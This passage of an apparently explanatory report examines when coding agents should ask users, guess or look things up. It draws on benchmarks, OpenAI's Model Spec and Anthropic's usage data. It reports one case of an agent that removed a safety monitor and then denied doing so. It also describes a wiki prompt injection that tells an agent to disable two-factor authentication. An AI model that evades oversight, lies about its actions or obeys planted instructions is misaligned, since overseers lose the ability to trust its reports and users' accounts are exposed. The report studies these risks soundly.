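As in HiL-Bench, a useful question that isn't on the list counts against the agent, which here also receives the false answer that nothing is ambiguous. Such questions should be fairly rare with contest problems, whose original text is nearly complete, but nobody could write a complete list of useful questions for an ordinary software project.

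The list can also include questions that a careful agent has no reason to ask. One task in *ClarifyCodeBench* describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes one card. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has a card to remove. But 100 operations can't remove more than 100 cards, so the rest of the request already implies that sentence. An agent that works this out and doesn't ask scores lower on question recall.

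### The cost of six programs per question

If 20 questions reach the fourth step, CONTRA has to write 120 programs before it asks the user anything. To reduce this work, a variant called CONTRA-Flash picks a question before checking it, which cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. F1 changed by less than two points with three of the models, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 50.5% to 35.7%, below Ask-or-Assume's 37.6%.

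The method also needs programs that are easy to run and compare. Mu and colleagues noted that ClarifyGPT is poorly suited to code that takes images or files as input or returns no value, and CONTRA has the same limitation. To compare two policies for handling declined cards, for instance, an agent would have to simulate Stripe's responses to a series of payments.

For work on real projects, CONTRA's developers built a Claude Code plugin that reviews a change after the agent writes it. The plugin lists decisions that the request left open, and can write a test that shows how an alternative would behave. In one demonstration, the agent was asked to add Brotli compression support to the Python library Requests. Brotli support needed version 1.25 or later of another library, `urllib3`, but Requests still allowed version 1.21.1. The plugin reported this mismatch along with four other decisions.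 Writing the code cost $0.47, and the review and test added $0.23.

The plugin listed 262 decisions across 40 tasks from six Python projects, and 44% of those decisions were missing from the agent's own account of its work. The plugin averaged more than six decisions per task, even though half of the requests were complete. The researchers did not measure how many of the decisions a developer would want to review.

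## Questioning a client before building: SWE-Clar

CONTRA's plugin lists open decisions after the agent has written the code. A freelancer usually has to settle the important ones earlier, because the client may not be available to answer questions throughout a long job. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether coding agents can do the same. Its benchmark, released in October, has 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace that employs several of the researchers.

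Clients paid at least $4,000 for each of the original jobs, but a task covers only three to seven requirements, which the researchers adapted so they could test them without the client's accounts or servers. Passing a task is therefore not the same as completing the original job.

### One conversation, two separate runs

Each task starts with an incomplete request and a folder of files, and has four steps:

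1. The agent inspects the files and questions a simulated client, which has the complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client. A second copy of Luna, the supervisor, checks each reply and sends faulty ones back for revision before the agent sees them.
2. When the agent decides it knows enough, the researchers freeze the record of the conversation and of what the agent found in the files.
3. In one run, the agent builds the software from that record and can't ask anything more. It passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test, which checks that the program does what the client required.
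4. In another run from the same record, the agent answers questions about how the software should behave. There are 512 of these questions in all. Luna gives 1 point for a correct answer, half a point for an incomplete one and nothing for a wrong one. The average is the clarification score.

SWE-Clar keeps the two runs separate because the exam questions could reveal requirements. Suppose a client wants to give refunds only for approved cancellations, and the agent never asked about this. The exam question "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" would alert the agent that it had missed a rule, and it might then add one to the software.

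The supervisor makes this client more reliable than the simulated users in earlier benchmarks and probably more reliable than many real clients. The supervisor requested revisions to 561 of 4,418 replies. The revisions corrected an error in 46% of those cases and introduced one in 2.9%.

### Results for nine models

| Model | Tasks passed, % (95% interval) | Clarification score, % | Single requirements passed, % | Cost per task, $ |
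|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 (58–76) | 87.5 | 88.5 | 5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (53–72) | 84.0 | 87.2 | 9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 (50–69) | 84.3 | 86.7 | 11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 (47–67) | 78.1 | 84.4 | 1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 (45–64) | 81.3 | 85.9 | 1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 (44–64) | 76.8 | 82.4 | 1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49 (39–59) | 76.9 | 82.2 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 (39–59) | 71.8 | 82.7 | 0.10 |
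| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 (30–49) | 73.2 | 77.8 | 0.10 |

GPT-6 Astra's interval overlaps with every other model's except GLM-5.3 Flash's, so the order near the top is uncertain. Astra also helped build the benchmark by identifying the requirements in the original conversations and working with people on the tests, which could give it an advantage.

Even Astra failed a third of the tasks, although it met 88.5% of the individual requirements. Missing one requirement is enough to fail a task, just as missing one gap is in HiL-Bench.

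### What the client's answers were worth

Li and colleagues measured the value of asking by running two of the cheaper models under three conditions: no client, the usual conversation with the client, and complete requirements from the start.

| Model and condition | Tasks passed, % | Clarification score, % | Single requirements passed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no client | 6 | 41.4 | 37.5 |
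| GPT-5.6 Luna, after asking | 49 | 71.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, complete requirements | 75 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, no client | 5 | 35.1 | 36.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, after asking | 39 | 73.2 | 77.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, complete requirements | 71 | 96.2 | 91.1 |

Luna's pass rate fell from 75% to 6% when information was missing, and rose to 49% when it asked questions. Asking therefore recovered 43 of the 69 lost points, or 62.3%. GLM-5.3 Flash's pass rate fell from 71% to 5% and rose to 39% with questions, so asking recovered 34 of 66 points, or 51.5%.

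The remaining gap is large enough to matter when choosing a model. Luna passed 75% of tasks when given complete requirements, while the far more expensive GPT-6 Astra passed 67% after questioning the client.

These figures probably overstate how much asking helps an ordinary client. The acceptance tests call the software in a fixed way and expect particular names for its inputs and outputs. An agent that can't ask the client may build the right behavior but fail the tests because it used the wrong names. A person could often accept the different names or have them changed quickly.

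### Questions never asked and answers misunderstood

The agents lacked information mostly because they stopped asking questions too soon. When they ended the conversation, they had complete answers about only 34% to 54% of the requirements left out of the request and files, depending on the model. (These averages exclude conversations of unusual length.) Their clarification scores are higher partly because they could sometimes infer the rest.

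The agents stopped asking early even though their instructions told them to question the client about anything unclear, and extra questions did not lower the score. These results, like the pass rates in HiL-Bench, are therefore weak evidence of how agents would treat a busy client without such instructions.

An agent also couldn't get all the requirements with one broad question, because the client had to reply by asking which part of the project the agent wanted to discuss. The agent therefore had to think of a topic before it could learn a rule about it.

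The agents also did not always understand the answers they got. In the question run, they got 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained wrong and gave incomplete answers on another 2.4% to 14.9%. These errors were far less common than requirements the agents never fully learned about.

Sometimes an agent explained a requirement correctly and then built it wrongly. In one task, Luna correctly stated that the program should report an error if its historical data was malformed, but return an empty result if the history was valid and merely empty. Its program began by converting the data to a list. In Python, that turns an empty dictionary, which was the wrong type of data here, into an empty list, which was valid:

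```python
list({})  # gives [], so the program no longer sees an error
```

Conversely, in another task, Luna's answer didn't mention what a filter should return if nothing matched, but its program handled that case correctly.

Requirements that a model explained correctly but built wrongly made up 6.1% to 7.8% of the 512, but their share of each model's failures varied much more. Astra failed about 11% of the requirements and had explained about two-thirds of those correctly, while GLM-5.3 Flash failed about 23% and had explained only a third of those correctly. Better questions would therefore probably help GLM-5.3 Flash more, while Astra would gain more from checking its program against the requirements it had explained correctly. SWE-Clar did not test this by running Astra with complete requirements.

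### Early questions against continuing ones

Li and colleagues give two reasons for asking all the questions first. One comes from the original Upwork conversations. In those where clients revealed requirements after the initial request, an average of 69.2% of these requirements came up in the first quarter of the time between the first and last recorded messages. But the timestamps don't show when the freelancer started coding, and nearly a third of these requirements came up later, when an agent limited to early questions could no longer have asked about them.

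The stronger reason is an experiment in which the agent could keep asking while it wrote the code.

| Model | Tasks passed, questions first, % | Tasks passed, questions throughout, % | Clarification score, questions first, % | Clarification score, questions throughout, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 26 | 71.8 | 59.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 13 | 73.2 | 50.9 |

This result is surprising because an agent that may ask at any time can still ask everything at the start. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers as they revised their code. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports a similar problem in 15 older models, which did an average of 39% worse on six kinds of task when the information arrived over several messages, often because they settled on an early assumption and did not recover. A simpler explanation is that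 agents with the option of asking later postponed their questions and never asked them. Both models in the SWE-Clar experiment were among the weakest of the nine, so stronger ones might be better at asking questions as they work.

### Users who stay available

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) tested coding agents with a simulated user on 75 tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. The user, modeled on demanding senior developers, starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and reveals requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with full instructions but 26.7% with this user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

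When a language model assigned causes to the failures, about a third of the causes were forgotten requirements and another third were technical bugs. About 12% were requirements the user had never mentioned, so the agents were not to blame for the whole drop. Because this user held requirements back, the result shows the harm of receiving them in pieces, but not whether an agent could have avoided that harm by asking earlier.

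In *SWE-Together*, the simulated user follows the intentions of a real person from a recorded session and intervenes only when the agent's progress calls for it. Its 109 tasks come from 11,260 such sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of the tasks and needed 1.38 corrections per task, with a mild hint counting as a fifth of a correction. MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% and needed 2.17. Across seven models, those that needed more corrections still passed fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.92).

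### When a late answer still helps

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing of an answer while keeping its content the same, which neither benchmark does. It removed a detail from a request and supplied it after a set share of the expected number of steps. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 on the tool-use tasks. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

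| Missing detail and type of task | Never supplied, % | After 10% of steps, % | After 50%, % | After 90%, % | In the request, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Which data to use, tool use | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, coding | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| Which data to use, coding | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| A rule or limit, coding | 56 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

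In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal at the start but hardly at all by the halfway point. According to the paper's summary, any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the coding results contradict this. Even after 90% of the expected steps, agents did better with any of the three kinds of detail than without it. One likely reason is that an agent can rewrite code after learning that it was wrong. The coding figures come from only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model per row, and some tasks were so short that all the timings fell on the same step.

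The benefit of knowing requirements from the start also depends on their type. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) added requirements that suit a particular user, such as a student who wants an explanation or a shop owner who can't install software. Stating all of them in the first message raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate only from 19% to 20%, in a single run. Many of these requirements concern how the agent explains, tests or hands over its work, so learning about them late may not force it to rebuild much.

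An agent should therefore ask about the goal, and about anything else that would be hard to change later, before it starts. Some gaps appear only during the work, as in HiL-Bench, and asking about them late is usually better than guessing. Since forgotten requirements caused so many failures in SWE-Interact, the agent should also keep a written list of the answers and check the finished program against it.

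Models may differ in how well they handle late requirements. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared five models on 58 replayed sessions. In 35 sessions, no request depended on events during the work, and GPT-6 Sol ranked first on these while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked fourth. In the other 23, some requests did depend on such events, and the two models swapped places. Each model ran each session only once, so these rankings could easily change, but they suggest that a model chosen for its results on complete instructions may not be the best one for a client who is still deciding what they want.

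## What developers tell agents to do, and what agents do in use

In the benchmarks, researchers decided how strongly to encourage agents to ask questions. In ordinary use, the company that trains the model sets its default behavior, the harness determines how it can ask, and users adjust both with settings and instructions.

### OpenAI's rules for unclear requests

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave, rather than how they currently behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the target is usually zero to three months ahead of the present.

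The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets the model handle an unclear request by giving an answer that works under more than one reading, making a safe guess and stating its assumptions, or asking. The model should assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. When it acts as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should minimize the expected harm from irreversible mistakes.

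Before an action with serious consequences, the model should lean toward asking if the instruction doesn't fit what the user otherwise seems to want, if the user may have made a slip such as leaving out "not", or if it is unclear where the instruction came from.

Instructions of unclear origin are a particular problem when an agent looks something up. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to the page to disable two-factor authentication. The agent should ask the user to confirm before changing anything.

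A lookup can also leak information. In another example, a web page suggests checking a tax credit by putting the user's income and Social Security number into a web address, and the agent should find a safer source instead. A coding agent could make a similar mistake by searching the web for an error message that contains a customer's details.

For longer tasks, OpenAI wanted the agent and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. For example, before booking a business trip to London, the agent lists its plan and assumptions, including non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It asks for corrections in the same message, so the user doesn't have to answer a series of questions.

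The product can also set the scope of what an agent may do without asking. If a user has turned on automatic editing in a coding app and asks for a memory leak to be fixed, the agent should fix it without asking for confirmation. OpenAI warned that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

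OpenAI has changed its Model Spec's guidance on when an agent should ask, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Under the changes, if something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

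The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also requires explicit, specific permission for side effects that burden the user far more than the request implies, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) reports. But OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the highest level, which no instruction can override, to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may matter little in practice because users could already approve particular side effects.

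There are also new rules on memory. The model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves, but it should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. It also shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference. In the payment example, if the owner has stated a general policy on declined cards, the agent shouldn't ask about it again. But if the owner once told the agent to charge a particular declined card again, the agent shouldn't treat that as a general policy.

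Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The example of the changed bank details is arguably one of these, since few people would object to a question there. The request to "add retries" is harder because a programmer would probably think of dropped connections, the other meaning could cost customers money, and nothing in the wording shows there is a choice to make.

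### Filling in details or stopping to ask

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. Elsewhere, Anthropic argues that an agent can act on what users want only if it knows when to stop and ask.

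In March 2026, OpenAI said agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. This differs from Anthropic's position in emphasis, but the two are compatible, because OpenAI also wants agents to ask before risky steps and Anthropic doesn't want them to ask needless questions. They differ most when a detail really is missing but a mistake would be easy to fix later. OpenAI's wording then favors guessing, while Anthropic's favors asking.

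This difference is hard to see in the agents' behavior. In the tests of commercial harnesses on HiL-Bench tasks, both Codex and Claude Code rarely asked questions under their default settings.

### What a harness can enforce

Claude Code's modes give the agent different amounts of freedom. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent behaves much like a simple chatbot in plan mode, but it can take many steps without the user's permission when automatic approval is on. Otherwise it needs permission to run shell commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started.

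An agent uses a permission prompt to ask whether it may edit a file, and a clarifying question to ask which behavior the user wants. The owner of the subscription business could approve every edit to the payment client without learning that "retries" had two meanings.

Barbaste and colleagues studied the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026 and found large differences in such controls. Mini-SWE-agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, only limits the number of steps and the cost. Codex combines policy rules and an operating-system sandbox with a language model that reviews requests for approval. When no person is available, such a model can, for example, reject a dangerous command, but it can't supply the owner's policy on declined cards if nobody has written it down.

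Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, the shell, so it has no dedicated way to ask a question. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified are still in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger, although the comparison involves different models and dates. This is less surprising because the benchmark's issues are fairly complete and nobody is there to answer questions. For the same reasons, a high score is weak evidence of how well a harness supports asking.

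Barbaste and colleagues also compared eight of the harnesses with their versions from three months earlier. Developers had been moving rules about the agent's behavior from the written prompt into configuration. This can make a rule more reliable, since models don't always act on their own judgment about which tools they need. But a program can enforce a rule only if it can detect when the rule applies. It can detect a command that deletes files, but not when the user and the agent understand a word differently.

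To look things up in a project, the eleven harnesses rely on exact text search, code parsers, file-name patterns and instruction files that they find automatically. None of them searches code by meaning using vector embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. An exact search for a function name that the model has invented usually returns nothing, so the agent learns without a separate check that its memory may be wrong. But an agent that doesn't know the right name may have to try several.

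### When nobody is there to answer

Many agents run without anyone watching. In Anthropic's study, Claude classified nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true share may be lower, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. But Anthropic also can't see whether someone reviews the work afterwards.

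People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude identified some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks probably raise more questions, yet agents working on them may be less likely to have someone to answer them.

The 2025 Model Spec included precautions that suit these runs. OpenAI required every agreed scope to have a time limit, after which the agent would stop until the user confirmed a new one. It also suggested that, before an irreversible step, the agent make a backup, try a dry run, or record how to reverse the action. These precautions reduce the damage from a wrong guess, but they don't tell the agent what the user wants.

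### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's study also provides the best public data on the questions agents ask in ordinary use. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, so it predates the latest models. It includes 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, sorted by the complexity of the user's goal.

In the study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with complexity than their interruptions did. The text doesn't give a ratio of questions to interruptions, so it doesn't support the claim that Claude asks twice as often as users interrupt.

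Anthropic also had Claude sort samples of these events by cause. The table shows the most common ones.

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | To offer a choice between approaches | 35 |
| Claude | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 |
| Claude | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 |
| Claude | To request missing credentials or access | 12 |
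| Claude | To get approval before acting | 11 |
| User | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32 |
| User | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
| User | They had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| User | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7 |
| User | To change the requirements | 5 |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, which is what most of the benchmarks test. Requests for credentials are usually unavoidable, because an agent can't recall a password it was never given. The two largest groups are harder to judge. A choice between approaches may depend on the user's preferences, or it may be a technical decision the user would rather leave to the agent. An agent that asks for test results may need something only the user can see, such as how a page looks on a particular phone, or it may have been able to run the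 test itself.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or corrections, which suggests that Claude sometimes asked too little. Claude could probably have requested or looked up some of that context, but the study doesn't separate these cases from other corrections, so their share is unknown.

The number of interruptions also understates how often agents fail to ask questions they should have asked, because a user who notices a wrong assumption can wait for the agent to finish and then correct it. An agent could therefore ask more often than people interrupt it and still not ask often enough.

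Anthropic warns that Claude may also stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Such questions could add up, since Anthropic reports elsewhere that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic also warns that features such as plan mode may affect the figures, and it couldn't inspect the sessions by hand for privacy reasons.

### How users supervise as they gain experience

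New users let Claude Code work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic suggests that people shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. Some may also have grown tired of approving everything, as OpenAI feared. Fatigue could explain the rise in automatic approval but not the rise in interruptions, though interruptions may also have risen because experienced users gave Claude harder tasks.

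At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. More capable models may account for both changes, so this doesn't show that interrupting less improves the work.

### Proceeding on a stated assumption

An agent can make a reasonable assumption, tell the user what it is, and continue in a way that is easy to reverse, instead of guessing silently or stopping to ask.

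In the payment example, the agent could assume that "retries" means repeating a request after a dropped connection. It would set `max_network_retries`, leave declined cards alone, and mention both decisions at the top of its summary. If the owner also wanted to charge declined cards again, the agent could add that later. Acting on the opposite assumption would be much worse, because the program might charge customers before the owner read the summary. A safe guess is therefore not always the most likely one, since leaving declined cards alone would be easier to correct even if most owners wanted to charge them again.

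This approach works only if the agent notices that it is making an assumption and reports it. CONTRA's plugin found many open decisions that the agent had left out of its account of its work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new Model Spec's definition of honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a case, disclosed by OpenAI a week earlier, in which one of the company's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. One case doesn't show how common this is, but it is a reason to compare the agent's summary with the changes to the files.

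The user also has to read the statement in time, and Anthropic's study offers only indirect evidence on whether users do. Some users interrupted the agent to supply context or corrections, which shows that they followed the work closely enough to catch mistakes, but not how many people read a summary at the end.

A wrong assumption can also do more damage in a longer run. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who is present would see a wrong assumption almost at once. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for an agent to do a lot of work based on a mistake. In a long run, the agent should state important assumptions at the start, as in OpenAI's London example, so the user can correct them before the work begins.

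Most actions seem reversible enough for this approach. In Anthropic's API data, only 0.8% of tool calls (about one in 125) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though a long task can involve many calls. Reversibility can also change during a task. An edit to the payment client is easy to undo while it exists only on a developer's machine, but harder to undo once it is deployed. Some agents in Anthropic's data deployed fixes directly to live web applications. An agent could instead make the edit on a stated assumption and wait for the owner's answer before deploying it.

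## A cost rule for choosing between the sources

Proceeding on a stated assumption makes sense when a mistake would be easy to fix and asking a question would take a lot of time or effort. The same comparison can also guide the choice among recall, documentation and a human. An agent should choose the source with the lowest total of the cost of using it and the expected loss from remaining errors.

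Let p, q and r be the chances of being right after recall, a lookup and a question. L is the loss if the agent is wrong, and c_doc and c_ask are the costs of a lookup and a question. The expected costs are:

- Recall: (1 − p) × L
- Lookup: c_doc + (1 − q) × L
- Question: c_ask + (1 − r) × L

### The payment client in minutes

As a made-up example, suppose a mistake takes 60 minutes to find and repair, a lookup takes 1 minute, and a question takes 10 minutes of the owner's time.

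| Decision | p | q | r | Recall, minutes | Lookup, minutes | Question, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax of a loop | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 16.0 |
| Name of the retry parameter | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| Policy on declined cards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 13.0 |

The agent should write the loop from memory, look up the parameter, and ask the owner about declined cards. Stripe's documentation doesn't include the owner's policy on declined cards, so checking it would waste a minute and still leave the agent with a 50% chance of being right.

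A lookup beats recall if it raises the chance of being right by more than c_doc / L, which is 1.7 percentage points here. Asking a human has to raise it by more than c_ask / L, which is 16.7 points. If the agent expects to be right 95% of the time after asking, it should ask only when it is less than about 78% sure.

An agent can also use two sources in turn. Reading the project's instruction file takes a minute, and if the policy is there, the agent avoids asking the owner a ten-minute question. If the file is as reliable as the owner's answer, reading it first saves time on average whenever the chance of finding the policy there is above one in ten.

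### How tests, reversibility and batching change the result

An invented parameter usually crashes the program in the next test run. If the agent can then fix it in two minutes, L is 2 instead of 60, and the expected time is 0.1 minutes for recall and 1.02 for a lookup. If tests catch only a share d of the wrong parameters, the average loss is 2d + 60(1 − d) minutes. With the values of p and q in the table, a lookup saves time only if that average is above 25 minutes, so recall becomes the better choice once the tests catch about 60% of such mistakes. A changed default, such as the number of automatic retries, rarely crashes anything, so the agent should still look it up.

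The loss also depends on which wrong guess the agent makes. Suppose it would take 8 minutes to add repeat charges later, but 600 minutes to refund customers and apologize after charging them against the owner's wishes. Even if the agent is 90% sure that the owner wants repeat charges, adding them has an expected loss of 60 minutes (0.1 × 600), while leaving them out has an expected loss of 7.2 minutes (0.9 × 8). Asking would take ten minutes, so the agent should leave them out and report that it did. Asking was the best choice in the table only because every mistake there meant losing 60 minutes.

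Batching questions saves time because it interrupts the person only once. If the interruption takes 8 of a question's 10 minutes and reading and answering take 2, four separate questions take 40 minutes, but four in one message take 16. Once the agent has to interrupt anyway, it can be worth asking about smaller gaps too. For the wording of an email to customers, with L at 10 minutes, p at 0.6 and r at 0.95, the expected time is 4 minutes for a guess, 10.5 for a separate question and 2.5 for a question added to the batch.

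However, an agent that saves up questions may build on a wrong assumption while it waits. Gulati and colleagues warn that one early mistake of this kind can lead to a series of irreversible errors.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a similar rule for LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value. With made-up values between 0 and 1, the choice might look like this:

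| Action | Value if the user wants to schedule | Value if the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing once the probability is above 37.5%, and opening the calendar is better than asking once it is above about 71%. If the user is concentrating on another task, an unwanted calendar is more annoying, which lowers its value and raises the probability LookOut needs before it acts. A coding agent has different options, since the user has already asked for the work and doing nothing is rarely acceptable.

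*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) scores questions by the expected value of perfect information, which measures how much it would help to learn something before deciding. The score is the sum of each possible answer's usefulness multiplied by its probability. For someone who needs help configuring Ubuntu, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" scores well because the user can answer it and the answer will probably help. Asking for the make of their wifi card is worse because the answer probably won't help. Asking whether they have one exact kernel version is also poor because the likely answer is an uninformative "no".

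Rao and Daumé trained a model on about 77,000 posts from technical help forums and had experts judge its choice of questions on 500 posts. The model's first choice matched an expert's pick for the best question 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a similar neural network without this scoring and 17.5% for random choice. But when they excluded the question originally asked on the forum from the candidates, the differences between the neural models were not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the formula itself improves questions.

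Under the cost rule, a perfect answer removes the whole expected loss from recall, (1 − p) × L, so an agent should spend no more than that to get one. The limit is 30 minutes for the policy on declined cards but only 3 for the parameter. Spending ten minutes to ask about the parameter is therefore a mistake, even if the owner is certain to know the answer.

### Agents that calculate the value of a question

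*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents that use tools such as travel booking services. Its system, SAGE-Agent, lists the tool calls that could fit a request and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. A question's value is how much its answer would raise the probability of the best call, on average.

Suppose a user says "cancel my subscription" but has two subscriptions, and the agent could pause or permanently cancel each one. That gives four possible calls, each with a probability of 0.25. Asking which subscription the user means would leave two calls at 0.5 each, so the question is worth 0.25. SAGE-Agent subtracts 0.5 from a question's value for each time it has already asked about the same detail, and it stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a tenth of the highest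 current probability.

With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of tool calls fully right on ambiguous requests and asked 1.39 questions per task. The most accurate of the four other methods got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. On requests with nothing missing, SAGE-Agent still asked an average of 1.08 questions, all presumably unnecessary. The next-best method asked about twice as many.

SAGE-Agent implements only part of the cost rule. Its cost term penalizes repeated questions but doesn't account for the user's time. It also treats all wrong calls as equally bad, although a permanent cancellation is harder to undo than a pause.

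Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, come closer to the full rule. Their method, REVOIR, works in three steps:

1. The model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It proposes questions, simulates the user's answers, and scores the action it would take after each answer.
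3. It asks only if the best question is worth more than acting at once, after subtracting the cost of reading and answering it. If the user can correct the agent afterwards, the value of acting includes what the agent would learn from the correction.

On household tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In another test, on ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method whose combined number of questions and corrections fell when users could correct its answers.

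More reasoning did not have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to reason and decide for itself, asked for very few clarifications at reasoning efforts above "low". These experiments used simulated users and did not involve coding. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that helps only together with a second one.

### Where the probabilities come from

An agent has to estimate its own p, and overconfidence leads it to rely on recall when it shouldn't. Suppose it reports 99% confidence in the parameter names of a rarely used library but is right only 80% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 0.6 minutes for recall and 1.6 for a lookup, so it chooses recall, but the true expected loss for recall is 12 minutes. Likewise, if it is 90% sure of the owner's policy but is right only half the time, it calculates an expected loss of 6 minutes for guessing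 and 13 for asking, so it guesses, but the true expected loss for guessing is 30 minutes.

Underconfidence does much less harm when lookups are quick, because an unnecessary one wastes only a minute. With q at 0.99, the agent should look up anything it is less than about 97% sure of, so it needs to reliably recognize what it knows almost for certain but doesn't need a precise estimate of its confidence.

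There are three common ways to estimate p. The first takes the least compute and uses the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, if the provider makes this available. DAG++ relies partly on this signal, so it misses wrong names to which the model gave high probability. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid token probabilities because these often vary with irrelevant features such as typos and text length.

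An agent can also ask any model how confident it is. REVOIR and the method in *Value of Information* (2026) both have a language model assign numbers to what the user might want. But models differ greatly in how well they judge their own abilities. When Li and colleagues asked models which tools they needed for tasks that required none, GPT-5 correctly named none 94% of the time, and one version of Qwen3 did so 8% of the time. The accuracy of a model's judgment also depends on the subject. Most models in the 2024 package study could recognize package names they had invented, but models did no better than chance at recognizing invented skills.

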